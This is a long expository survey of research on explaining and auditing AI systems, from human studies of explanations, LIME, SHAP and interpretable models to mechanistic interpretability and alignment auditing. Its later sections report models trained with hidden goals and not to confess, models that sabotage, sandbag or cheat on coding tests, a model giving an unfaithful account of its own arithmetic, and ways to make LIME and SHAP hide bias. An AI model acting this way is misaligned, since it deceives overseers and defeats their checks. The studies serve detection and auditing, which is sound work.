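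Expertise sometimes helps. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which laypeople who saw AI explanations were more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, so it is hard to say in general whether laypeople or experts benefit more. It also reports that radiologists in a study by Prinster and colleagues were more accurate with explanations of the particular image's features than with explanations based on typical examples.

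Some null results may arise simply because participants skip the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that a research team analysed its data and realised it had wrongly assumed that participants read every explanation in detail. An experiment in which people skip the explanations measures the effect of offering them rather than of reading them. That is still useful, because applicants and officials skip things too, but a court can't use it to determine what a careful reader would have learned.

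### Matching the disclosure to the task

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because the added information was relevant to some of the questions participants faced but not to others. The apartment formula shows what the model will predict, and people who saw a short version of it predicted the model's output well. To notice an unusual apartment, they needed the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which everyone already had, so the formula could only distract them. FairAware's scores by group are directly relevant to which group is worst off. The charts in the bar exam study show how one candidate compares with others, which is irrelevant to whether the model discriminates.

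This account also predicts that seeing the formula would help people notice a different kind of error. If the apartment model had added $350,000 for every school nearby, a reader of the formula could have objected to the weight itself, much as a doctor could object to the negative weight for asthma in the pneumonia model. None of these experiments tested that. In the apartment experiments, the weights were reasonable for most apartments, and the errors came from applying them to an unusual one.

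The order in which people see information also seems to matter. In the third apartment experiment, people committed to a price before learning there was a model, and seeing the formula afterward did no measurable harm. A lender could ask its loan officers to read the file and write down their view before seeing the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose both this approach and hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them as ideas for further testing.

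### What auditors can do that participants could not

None of these experiments recruited professional auditors, and the results may not apply to them because of how the tasks were designed. Participants judged few cases, from 8 in the bar exam study to 56 in the parole study, and the researchers chose which ones. Participants mostly had no tools for sorting cases or rerunning the model, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. The apartment experiments paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so participants earned no more for checking a suspicious price.

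An auditor of the bar exam model could take one Black man's application, change only his race and see the prediction change from fail to pass. The participants could not do this. An auditor would still have to choose the right case, because the same change to a woman's application would make no difference.

Auditors also have days or weeks, while most of these participants had about an hour or less. FairAware's users spent an average of 17 minutes on their tasks, and their understanding still improved slightly. But a real audit file may contain hundreds of pages, so overload could be a bigger problem for an auditor than for someone looking at a two-line formula. Short experiments can't show whether the benefit of more time outweighs the overload from more material.

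The lay samples are better evidence about applicants. A person who has been refused a loan usually has no training in statistics and reads the explanation once. She has a stronger reason than a paid participant to read it carefully, but she sees only her own case. If people who saw eight predictions could not work out a rule as simple as the one in the bar exam study, a single refusal letter is very unlikely to reveal discrimination, however many accurate facts the lender puts in it.

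## Tests of explanations added to opaque models

When a large neural network makes the decision, a method separate from the network produces the reasons in a refusal letter, so they may be wrong as well as incomplete. If such explanations are the fallback for models nobody understands, their value depends on how faithful they are to the model.

### How a local surrogate works

LIME, the tool in Creel's flu example, explains a decision with a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates a complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to work on any model without examining the model's internal workings (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

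Suppose the loan network refuses an applicant with four years of steady income and two missed payments. LIME makes many altered copies of her application, runs the network on each copy and records the scores. It then fits a short weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, choosing the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σ closeness of the copy to her application × (network's score − surrogate's score)²

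A limit on the number of inputs keeps the weighted sum short, and the weights serve as the explanation. If a loan applicant's missed payments get a large negative weight and her address gets none, the lender will tell her that the missed payments counted against her and that her address made no difference.

The result can depend on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the hidden model is the points rule, and the copies vary only her years of income. Copies with three, four and five years get 6, 8 and 10 points for income, so the surrogate correctly gives 2 points per year. Copies with zero to eight years include some past the five-year cap, and the best straight line through all nine, weighted equally, rises by only 1.33 points per year, although each extra year actually adds either 2 points or none. According to *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness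 and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that local explanations are sensitive to this choice of range.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves very irregularly even for inputs close to the case being explained, there may be no short sum that approximates it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result. But an imperfect surrogate can still expose a model that is accurate for the wrong reasons. LIME showed that a classifier with 94 percent accuracy used words such as "Posting" to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. In the training data, 99 percent of the examples containing that word were about atheism.

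### How a counterfactual explanation works

Counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU thought might be enough for CK, don't need a surrogate. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Ideally, the lender reruns the model on altered applications and reports the smallest change that wins approval. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, and they think none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic.

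The smallest change depends on how one measures size. Under the points rule, the applicant with four years and two missed payments would have got the loan with one more year or one fewer missed payment. Both options change one figure by one, but she can wait a year and can't undo a missed payment unless the lender recorded it by mistake. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts they can change. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that the lender would need to know how hard each change is for that applicant. This is difficult to find out, and a change may prove harder or easier than expected once she tries it.

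Counterfactual explanations are easier to verify than surrogate models because one run of the original model on the altered application can confirm a counterfactual. A surrogate's weights are estimates, which a single run can't confirm.

### Fidelity, and what an average can hide

Researchers often judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. Suppose the lender fits one surrogate to the network's decisions on 1,000 applicants, 80 of whom belong to a minority. The surrogate agrees with the network on 950 applicants. The other 50 are all minority applicants whom the network refused and the surrogate would approve.

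| | Applicants | Surrogate agrees | Fidelity | Network approves | Surrogate approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 920 | 920 | 100% | 736 (80%) | 736 (80%) |
| Minority | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 20 (25%) | 70 (87.5%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 756 (75.6%) | 806 (80.6%) |

The lender can truthfully claim 95 percent fidelity, but for minority applicants the surrogate agrees with the network less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. An auditor who studied the surrogate would conclude that the lender slightly favours minority applicants, when it actually approves them less than a third as often as everyone else. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would reveal the problem. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the quality of real explanation methods differed between demographic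 groups, sometimes even when the underlying model was fair.

Even a surrogate with high fidelity in every group can give the wrong reasons for a model's decisions, because two models can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions by using race, which the model never used. A defendant would then hear a false and inflammatory reason. A surrogate could also give an innocent reason for decisions that depended on something objectionable.

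### Early failures

Tests in the late 2010s found serious faults in some explanation methods. Some of these methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a network responds to. When researchers scrambled the weights of image-recognition networks, destroying what the networks had learned, some maps hardly changed, so they can't have depended much on that learning. Rudin shows a similar problem with a photograph of a husky. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", perhaps because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label.

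A dishonest developer can also make a biased model look fair. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* reports that Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to make LIME and SHAP, another widely used method, produce arbitrary explanations. For example, a lender could build a system that recognises the altered copies, because many of them, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of steady income, look unlike any real application. The system would judge real applicants by their addresses but use the points rule for the odd-looking copies. LIME would then report that missed payments mattered and addresses didn't.

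Explanation methods often disagree with one another, which can make it even easier to mislead an auditor. Rozario and Čevora (2023) point out in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* that a developer can try several methods and present the one that found no bias. Their paper comes from a consultancy and contains no experiments, but it cites a study in which most developers settled these disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as using their favourite method. An auditor can guard against selective reporting by choosing the method before seeing any results.

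### What recent tests find

SHAP takes the difference between one applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose applicants get 6 points for income on average and lose 3 for missed payments, so the average score is 3. The applicant with four years and two missed payments gets 8 and loses 6, for a score of 2. SHAP assigns +2 to her income and −3 to her missed payments, which add up to the difference of −1. The calculation is this simple only because the points rule adds up separate contributions. When inputs interact, SHAP averages over all the combinations of inputs that could be held fixed, and 20 inputs have 1,048,576 combinations. KernelSHAP, a common version, estimates the answer from a sample of these combinations.

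*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares KernelSHAP's and LIME's estimates of how much each input matters with a known answer. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained a model on a 2022 American health survey of 442,067 respondents to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model adds up contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each input matters overall. With 500 samples, KernelSHAP put roughly 93 percent of pairs of inputs in the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87). LIME managed roughly 81 percent (about 0.63), however many samples it used. They write that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important inputs, but the overlap they report works out at about six correct out of ten.

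This test is somewhat unfair to LIME, which describes individual cases rather than a model's overall behaviour. The more important limitation is that the test needs a model whose workings people already know. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a deep network works, and deep networks are where people need explanations most.

Results also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scores explanations on a measure of faithfulness that gives random ones about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality. A lender therefore can't rely on good results from different data.

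To test an explanation of a text model's output, researchers can mask the words it marks as important and measure how much the output changes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses such tests because an explanation can seem reasonable to readers without being true of the model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied them to 100 examples with a small language model. LIME, KernelSHAP and a new variant of SHAP all did better than picking words at random or measuring the effect of removing one word at a time. Their explanations are therefore at least partly true of the model, but masked text differs from the model's usual input, so the gaps themselves may cause some of the change in output.

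### Whether better methods could solve the problem

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that better methods for explaining single decisions won't be enough. They consider how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. An applicant who knows only her own result can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. An explanation lets her rule out more, but they call it informative only if the remaining models form a less complex set, where complexity means, roughly, how well the set can fit random noise.

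Without further assumptions, counterfactuals are provably uninformative about models whose output varies smoothly with their inputs, and SHAP is provably uninformative about decision trees. For example, a loan applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. This tells her what the model does with two applications, but if the model can be arbitrarily complex, it could still do almost anything with the rest.

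The same methods become informative if the model is simple enough. SHAP works for shallow trees, for example, and counterfactuals work if there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region of similar applicants. The fallback would then require the developer to disclose something about the model as a whole before one explanation could support conclusions about it.

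Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the current methods could be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act, but their proofs don't quite establish that the methods are inappropriate. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, and a true counterfactual can help an applicant even if it reveals almost nothing about how the network treats other people. The proofs are a bigger problem for an auditor, who needs that information.

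### Models that are comprehensible for some people

Some developers build hybrid models, which apply a few readable rules and pass every case the rules don't cover to an opaque model. For example, a lender could approve anyone with five years of steady income and no missed payments, refuse anyone with more than five missed payments, and use the opaque model for everyone else. Applicants covered by a rule can check the decision themselves, while the others need an explanation from a separate tool.

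Jabbar Zare and colleagues investigated who gets decisions that follow readable rules. Suppose a lender's readable rules cover 644 of 920 majority applicants and 16 of 80 minority applicants. The lender can say that 66 percent of its decisions follow readable rules, but the figure is 70 percent for the majority and 20 percent for the minority.

Researchers tested four ways of building hybrid models on three datasets on incomes, employment and defendants in Florida. They retrained each version 1,000 times on resampled data and kept the models that were almost as accurate as the original. Substantial gaps by age, gender or race appeared in nearly all settings, and some approached 100 points. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of all cases. With one method, the rules generally covered African-American defendants less often than other groups.

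Equally accurate models also often differed in which individuals they assigned to the rules. Whether someone gets a decision she can check may therefore depend on chance differences in training. When Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited the gap to 5 points during training, the gaps on new data shrank considerably with little loss of accuracy, but the arbitrary treatment of individuals remained.

The gaps near 100 points are extremes among thousands of trained models, so a typical hybrid would have a smaller gap. A readable decision isn't necessarily favourable, since a rule can also refuse people. The study also didn't test whether people covered by the rules understood their decisions better. But a regulator that accepts a hybrid because most of its decisions are comprehensible should at least check which people receive those decisions.

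### Rudin's case for avoiding the fallback

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants people to use comprehensible models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a completely faithful one could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a person reading it can't tell whether it is wrong in her case.

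This argument applies to surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model, but not to a counterfactual, which is a much narrower claim and can be completely true. Rudin's other arguments apply to both kinds of explanation. If an opaque system makes strange decisions, its developers may have to look for faults in both the model and the explanation method. And a judge who can read a rule can see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and allow for it.

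Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data incorrectly. If clerks get each entry wrong 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 2 percent of forms with two entries. This is an argument for using few inputs rather than for comprehensibility itself, but comprehensible models often use few.

Rudin considers a rule that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a comprehensible model performs equally well. This goes beyond the GDPR and the AI Act. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate comprehensible models are on the same task, which would let a regulator see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

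### Whether comprehensible models are less accurate

These proposals would achieve little if comprehensible models usually performed much worse. Rudin calls it a myth that comprehensible models must be less accurate, and gives several examples. Three short rules based on age, sex and past crimes predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. In 2018, FICO asked competition entrants to build an opaque model of credit risk and then explain it. Comprehensible models performed just as well, and one from Rudin's own team won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

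She also gives a reason to expect this. The data often allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, and she calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large enough, at least one model in it is probably simple. This makes it plausible that a good simple model exists for a given task, but someone still has to find it.

The heart attack study supports her view. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten types of model by the chance that each would rank someone who had had a heart attack above someone who hadn't. The comprehensible model scored 0.843 and the best opaque one 0.844. The choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that reflected an earlier diagnosis of heart disease or a chest scan lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best model and the worst.

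The comprehensible model was no fairer, though. It detected 75 percent of women's heart attacks and 89 percent of men's, and an opaque model had almost the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed the gap by editing the comprehensible model, but setting separate thresholds for women and men worked about as well on the opaque one. The comprehensible model did let people see the cause of the gap. Sex affected its predictions partly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

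Other results show that comprehensible models can be less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using an accuracy score from 0 to 1. XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees, beat the best comprehensible model on six, mostly by small margins. The best comprehensible model was often the paper's own neural network, which some readers may not find comprehensible. Without that network, XGBoost led the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 to 0.19. Rudin would probably object to the comparison, since she thinks it unfair to judge comprehensible models by decision-tree methods from 1984. The comparison also did not include the type of model used in the heart attack study.

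It is hard to say which result is more typical because, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) notes, systematic evaluations of comprehensible methods are still scarce. The paper tests sixteen of these methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to keep models small take significantly longer to train, which fits Rudin's admission that such models require more effort. A lender can settle the question for its own data by training both kinds of model, as Rudin's weaker rule would in effect require.

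### Language and images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as years of income. Rudin limits her main claim about accuracy to such data and accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that comprehensible models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on tables.

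For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of their training photographs. Such a network might identify a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. These similarities determine the answer, so the explanation is part of the model rather than added afterwards. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were derived from. But the network calculates the similarities in layers that are hard to interpret. A user can see that two heads matched without knowing whether the match depended on their shape, colour or the background.

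Rudin offers no interpretable equivalent for language, and no model that a person could work through by hand can do what current language models do. For complex systems, Rozario and Čevora recommend rigorous testing, along with enough disclosure for outsiders to repeat it. They compare this to medicine, where doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown because trials have shown that they are safe and effective. Unlike researchers running a drug trial, however, a lender may owe a reason to each applicant it refuses. The lack of comprehensible language models is also a poor reason for a lender to use an opaque model when its applications consist of a few figures in a table.

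## Studies of language models whose inner workings can be inspected

Some developers publish their language models' weights, while others keep the weights private but let their own researchers examine them. In both cases the researchers have access to the whole model, so secrecy isn't the reason if they can't explain why it gave an answer.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out a network's internal computations from its weights and its activations, which are the numbers its nodes produce while processing an input. They need access to both before they can start. If transparency means disclosure, their work therefore depends on transparency, whereas the fallback view reserves explanation tools for cases where transparency fails.

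### What comes with the weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares closed models, which take in and return text by a hidden procedure, with open-weight ones. The paper is written for scientists, but people judging an AI system have much the same problem, because both groups want to infer how a system will behave from how it has behaved in tests.

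A company can change a closed model after an auditor tests it but before the auditor reaches a verdict. Michaelov and colleagues cite a finding that performance at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who tested the March version would have badly misjudged the June one. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep testing the same model for as long as they like.

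A closed product also surrounds the language model with other parts, such as hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If a loan assistant always gets its sums right, an auditor can't tell whether the model or the calculator did the arithmetic. An auditor who has the weights can run the model alone to find out what it does. But a loan applicant dealt with the whole product, and a filter may have altered the answer she received, so the auditor would need the other parts too to judge her case.

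Researchers with access to a model's weights can also see how likely each answer was. A language model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, and separate software then picks one. A doctor who uses a model's diagnosis would want to know whether the second most likely disease was almost as likely as the first or much less likely. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, the stated probability is not guaranteed to match the calculated one.

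| What a judge may want to know | Closed model | Weights only | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system produce this output at all? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is this the same model as last month? | Usually can't check | Yes, with a saved copy | Yes, with a saved copy |
| How likely were the other possible answers? | Rarely available | Yes | Yes |
| What happened inside the model? | No | Researchers can investigate | Researchers can investigate |
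| Which training data led to this behaviour? | No | Usually not | Researchers can investigate |

One saved conversation in which a closed product gives a discriminatory answer proves that the product can do so, and that may be all a complainant needs.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that developers often call a release open when they have withheld the training data or part of the code. Without these, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. If the questions in a public test were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory, and an auditor who has only the weights may be unable to tell. Auditors also need the data to trace a fault to its source. The weights might help them show that a model links certain addresses with unpaid loans, but not whether it learned this from biased past decisions. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM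 as models whose developers have also released data, training code and saved copies from different stages of training.

Publishing weights also carries risks. Özcan and colleagues stress that a developer can't recall published weights, and that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard tests often miss this. An auditor's approval of the published weights therefore doesn't cover the altered copy that a lender runs. Giving the weights only to auditors would avoid some of these risks, but everyone else would have to rely on the auditors.

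### How researchers trace a computation

Access to all of a language model's activations isn't enough to interpret them. Labeling the nodes one by one doesn't work because a single node often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has nodes.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to stand in for parts of the first. Its units are called features. Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

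(difference between the replacement's output and the original's)² + penalty for active features

The first term keeps the replacement close to the original. The second pushes it to use few features at a time, and rarely active features tend to be easier to name. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If these texts are all about Texas, the researchers label the feature "Texas", though such labels are rough and often leave out part of what the feature responds to.

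The next step is to calculate how features affect one another on a given prompt. The contribution of one feature to another is

contribution = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

and the contributions to a feature add up. This is the same arithmetic as in the loan rule. The sums are this simple only because Ameisen and colleagues hold other parts of the model fixed. One of these is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Their method can therefore trace what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

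The resulting diagram is too large to read, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the answer. It typically discards nine in ten features and keeps about 80 percent of the explained behaviour. The smaller diagram can still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, which researchers sort into groups by hand.

All of this describes the replacement, which is itself a surrogate, although it is fitted to the model's internal signals as well as its answers. Ameisen and colleagues add corrections so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt they are studying. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that both reach the output in the same way. The test for that is to change something inside the original model and see whether it has the effect the diagram predicts.

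Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This result is evidence that the model itself used the Texas step shown in the diagram.

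Inspecting a model can also show researchers that their expectations were wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a team that set out to show that Claude writes rhyming verse without planning the rhyme. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line. When the team suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

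### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features dealt with rough sizes, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. Another group dealt only with last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these features point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

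The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features active as before. The explanation was clear and described a correct method, but not the one the model had used.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, whereas its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to make its answers more accurate. Its explanation of a sum therefore need not match the method it used.

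A false explanation can also lead a judge to expect the wrong mistakes. When the correct sum is 95, someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and forgetting a carry never makes an answer too high. If the model instead combines a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit, a poor estimate could give 85 or 105. An auditor who believed that the model carries the 1 might check only for forgotten carries.

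The same problem arises when a lender uses a language model to read applications. If an applicant asks the model why it refused her and it answers that she missed two payments, it may be repeating what loan officers usually write in rejection letters. The answer might still be true, but the CJEU requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", and the model's answer is weak evidence of what that procedure was.

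The addition study also supports the case for understanding mechanisms. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Testing the model only on sums would not have revealed this connection.

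### How much of the model this covers

These examples come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those diagrams captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

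The replacement also matches the original model only loosely when it runs without corrections. For a small test model, the largest replacement predicted the same next word or piece of a word as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The figure would be higher for ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out the easy prompts, on which the original's prediction had a probability of at least 80 percent.

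The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Reading a label for each, at one per second without stopping, would take about 347 days. Researchers therefore study one prompt at a time, which Anthropic says takes a few hours even for a prompt of tens of words. If a lender's language model had assessed 1,000 very short applications and each took three hours to trace, the work would take 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. If a quarter of the traces were informative, the lender would learn something about 250 of the decisions.

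The figures date from March 2025, and better tools may raise them. An auditor can still use an incomplete trace as evidence that a model is at fault, but would be unwise to clear a model because a trace reveals no fault. If a trace shows that an applicant's address drove a refusal, and suppressing the address features turns the refusal into an approval, the auditor has strong evidence of a fault. If the trace shows no influence from the address, the address may still have acted through a part of the model that the method doesn't cover.

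### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

In the addition study, the researchers chose the question and knew the right answer. An auditor often doesn't know what is wrong or whether anything is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic imitated this by planting a hidden goal in a language model and having others look for it.

The goal concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained the model on fictional documents in which reward models have odd preferences, such as for chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to act on some of these preferences and not to reveal them. Afterwards, the model also satisfied preferences that had appeared only in the documents, for example by ending poems with a verse about the poem itself.

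Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare methods, and no team can repeat the investigation once it knows the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun in which AI agents replaced the human teams. Each agent could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. An agent working alone found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other models, because they had used this game while developing the agents.

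Anthropic says that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were the key to winning. The training data contained documents that described the reward models' supposed preferences in plain English, so an agent that found the right ones could read what the model was trying to satisfy without decoding any activations. That is a success for disclosure of the training data, which an outsider who had downloaded only the weights would not have had. The result also can't show how well interpretability tools would have worked alone.

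Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model's computations, this time knowing about the goal. One feature that represented the supposed preferences was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same text outside the format of a conversation. The preferences had apparently become part of how the model behaved whenever it answered a user.

Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 percent. In an answer about law schools, reminders to call the emergency services fell from 42 to 6 percent of responses, and reminders to vote from 56 percent to none. The model's habit of recommending chocolate, however, depended mostly on other features active in any discussion of recipes, probably because training had rewarded that habit directly. An auditor who described all these behaviours as effects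 of one hidden goal would have been only partly right.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the auditing methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier than finding a hidden goal.

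### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Results from a single model may depend on how its makers trained it, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. It learned the behaviour either from documents that described it or from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which was more effective than the other.

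An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a lenient standard for an auditor who might have to accuse a company of wrongdoing. When the agent could only converse with the model, 35.5 percent of attempts succeeded.

The table shows the average results when Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent one of five tools that read or alter the model's activations.

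| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of the tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Less effective | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From demonstrations | Less effective | Almost none |
| From documents | More effective | Down by 3.5 points |
| From demonstrations | More effective | Down by 3.8 points |

The tools helped on the easiest models and slightly worsened results on the hardest. The best results came from having a second AI model write many varied prompts and collecting the answers. In the most successful version, the model under investigation continued pieces of text instead of replying in a conversation, and the agent found 58 percent of the behaviours.

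Sheshadri and colleagues class that method as "black-box" because it doesn't look at activations. But it requires more control over the input than a chat window normally allows, and anyone who holds the weights has that control. Here disclosure made the model easier to question, and the agent did best without trying to understand the model's internal workings.

The tools that read activations often found relevant evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, one tool found features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The apartment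 formula may have distracted people in a similar way.

Sometimes the features made a large difference. With conversation alone, the agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that listed active features, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about. But two of the methods that sent many prompts each succeeded in 15.

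Testing a model from outside has limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which such testing was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. If a model can behave well whenever someone is checking, more checks of the same kind won't help much, and access to its internals may be the only other source of evidence.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

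Planting behaviours in a model is convenient because researchers then know what an audit should find, but it may leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, which would make their 56 models easier to audit than one whose faults arose gradually. Faults in a lender's model would usually arise gradually.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults of that sort. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in language models' answers to real users' prompts and then edit the prompts to find the cause. One model, Gemma-3-27B, had to explain a piece of code that defined this function:

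randomNum(max, min) = (random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

The smallest possible result of randomNum(10, 2) is 0 + 2 = 2 and the largest is 9 + 2 = 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had misled the model. This test required no knowledge of the model's weights, and a complete investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

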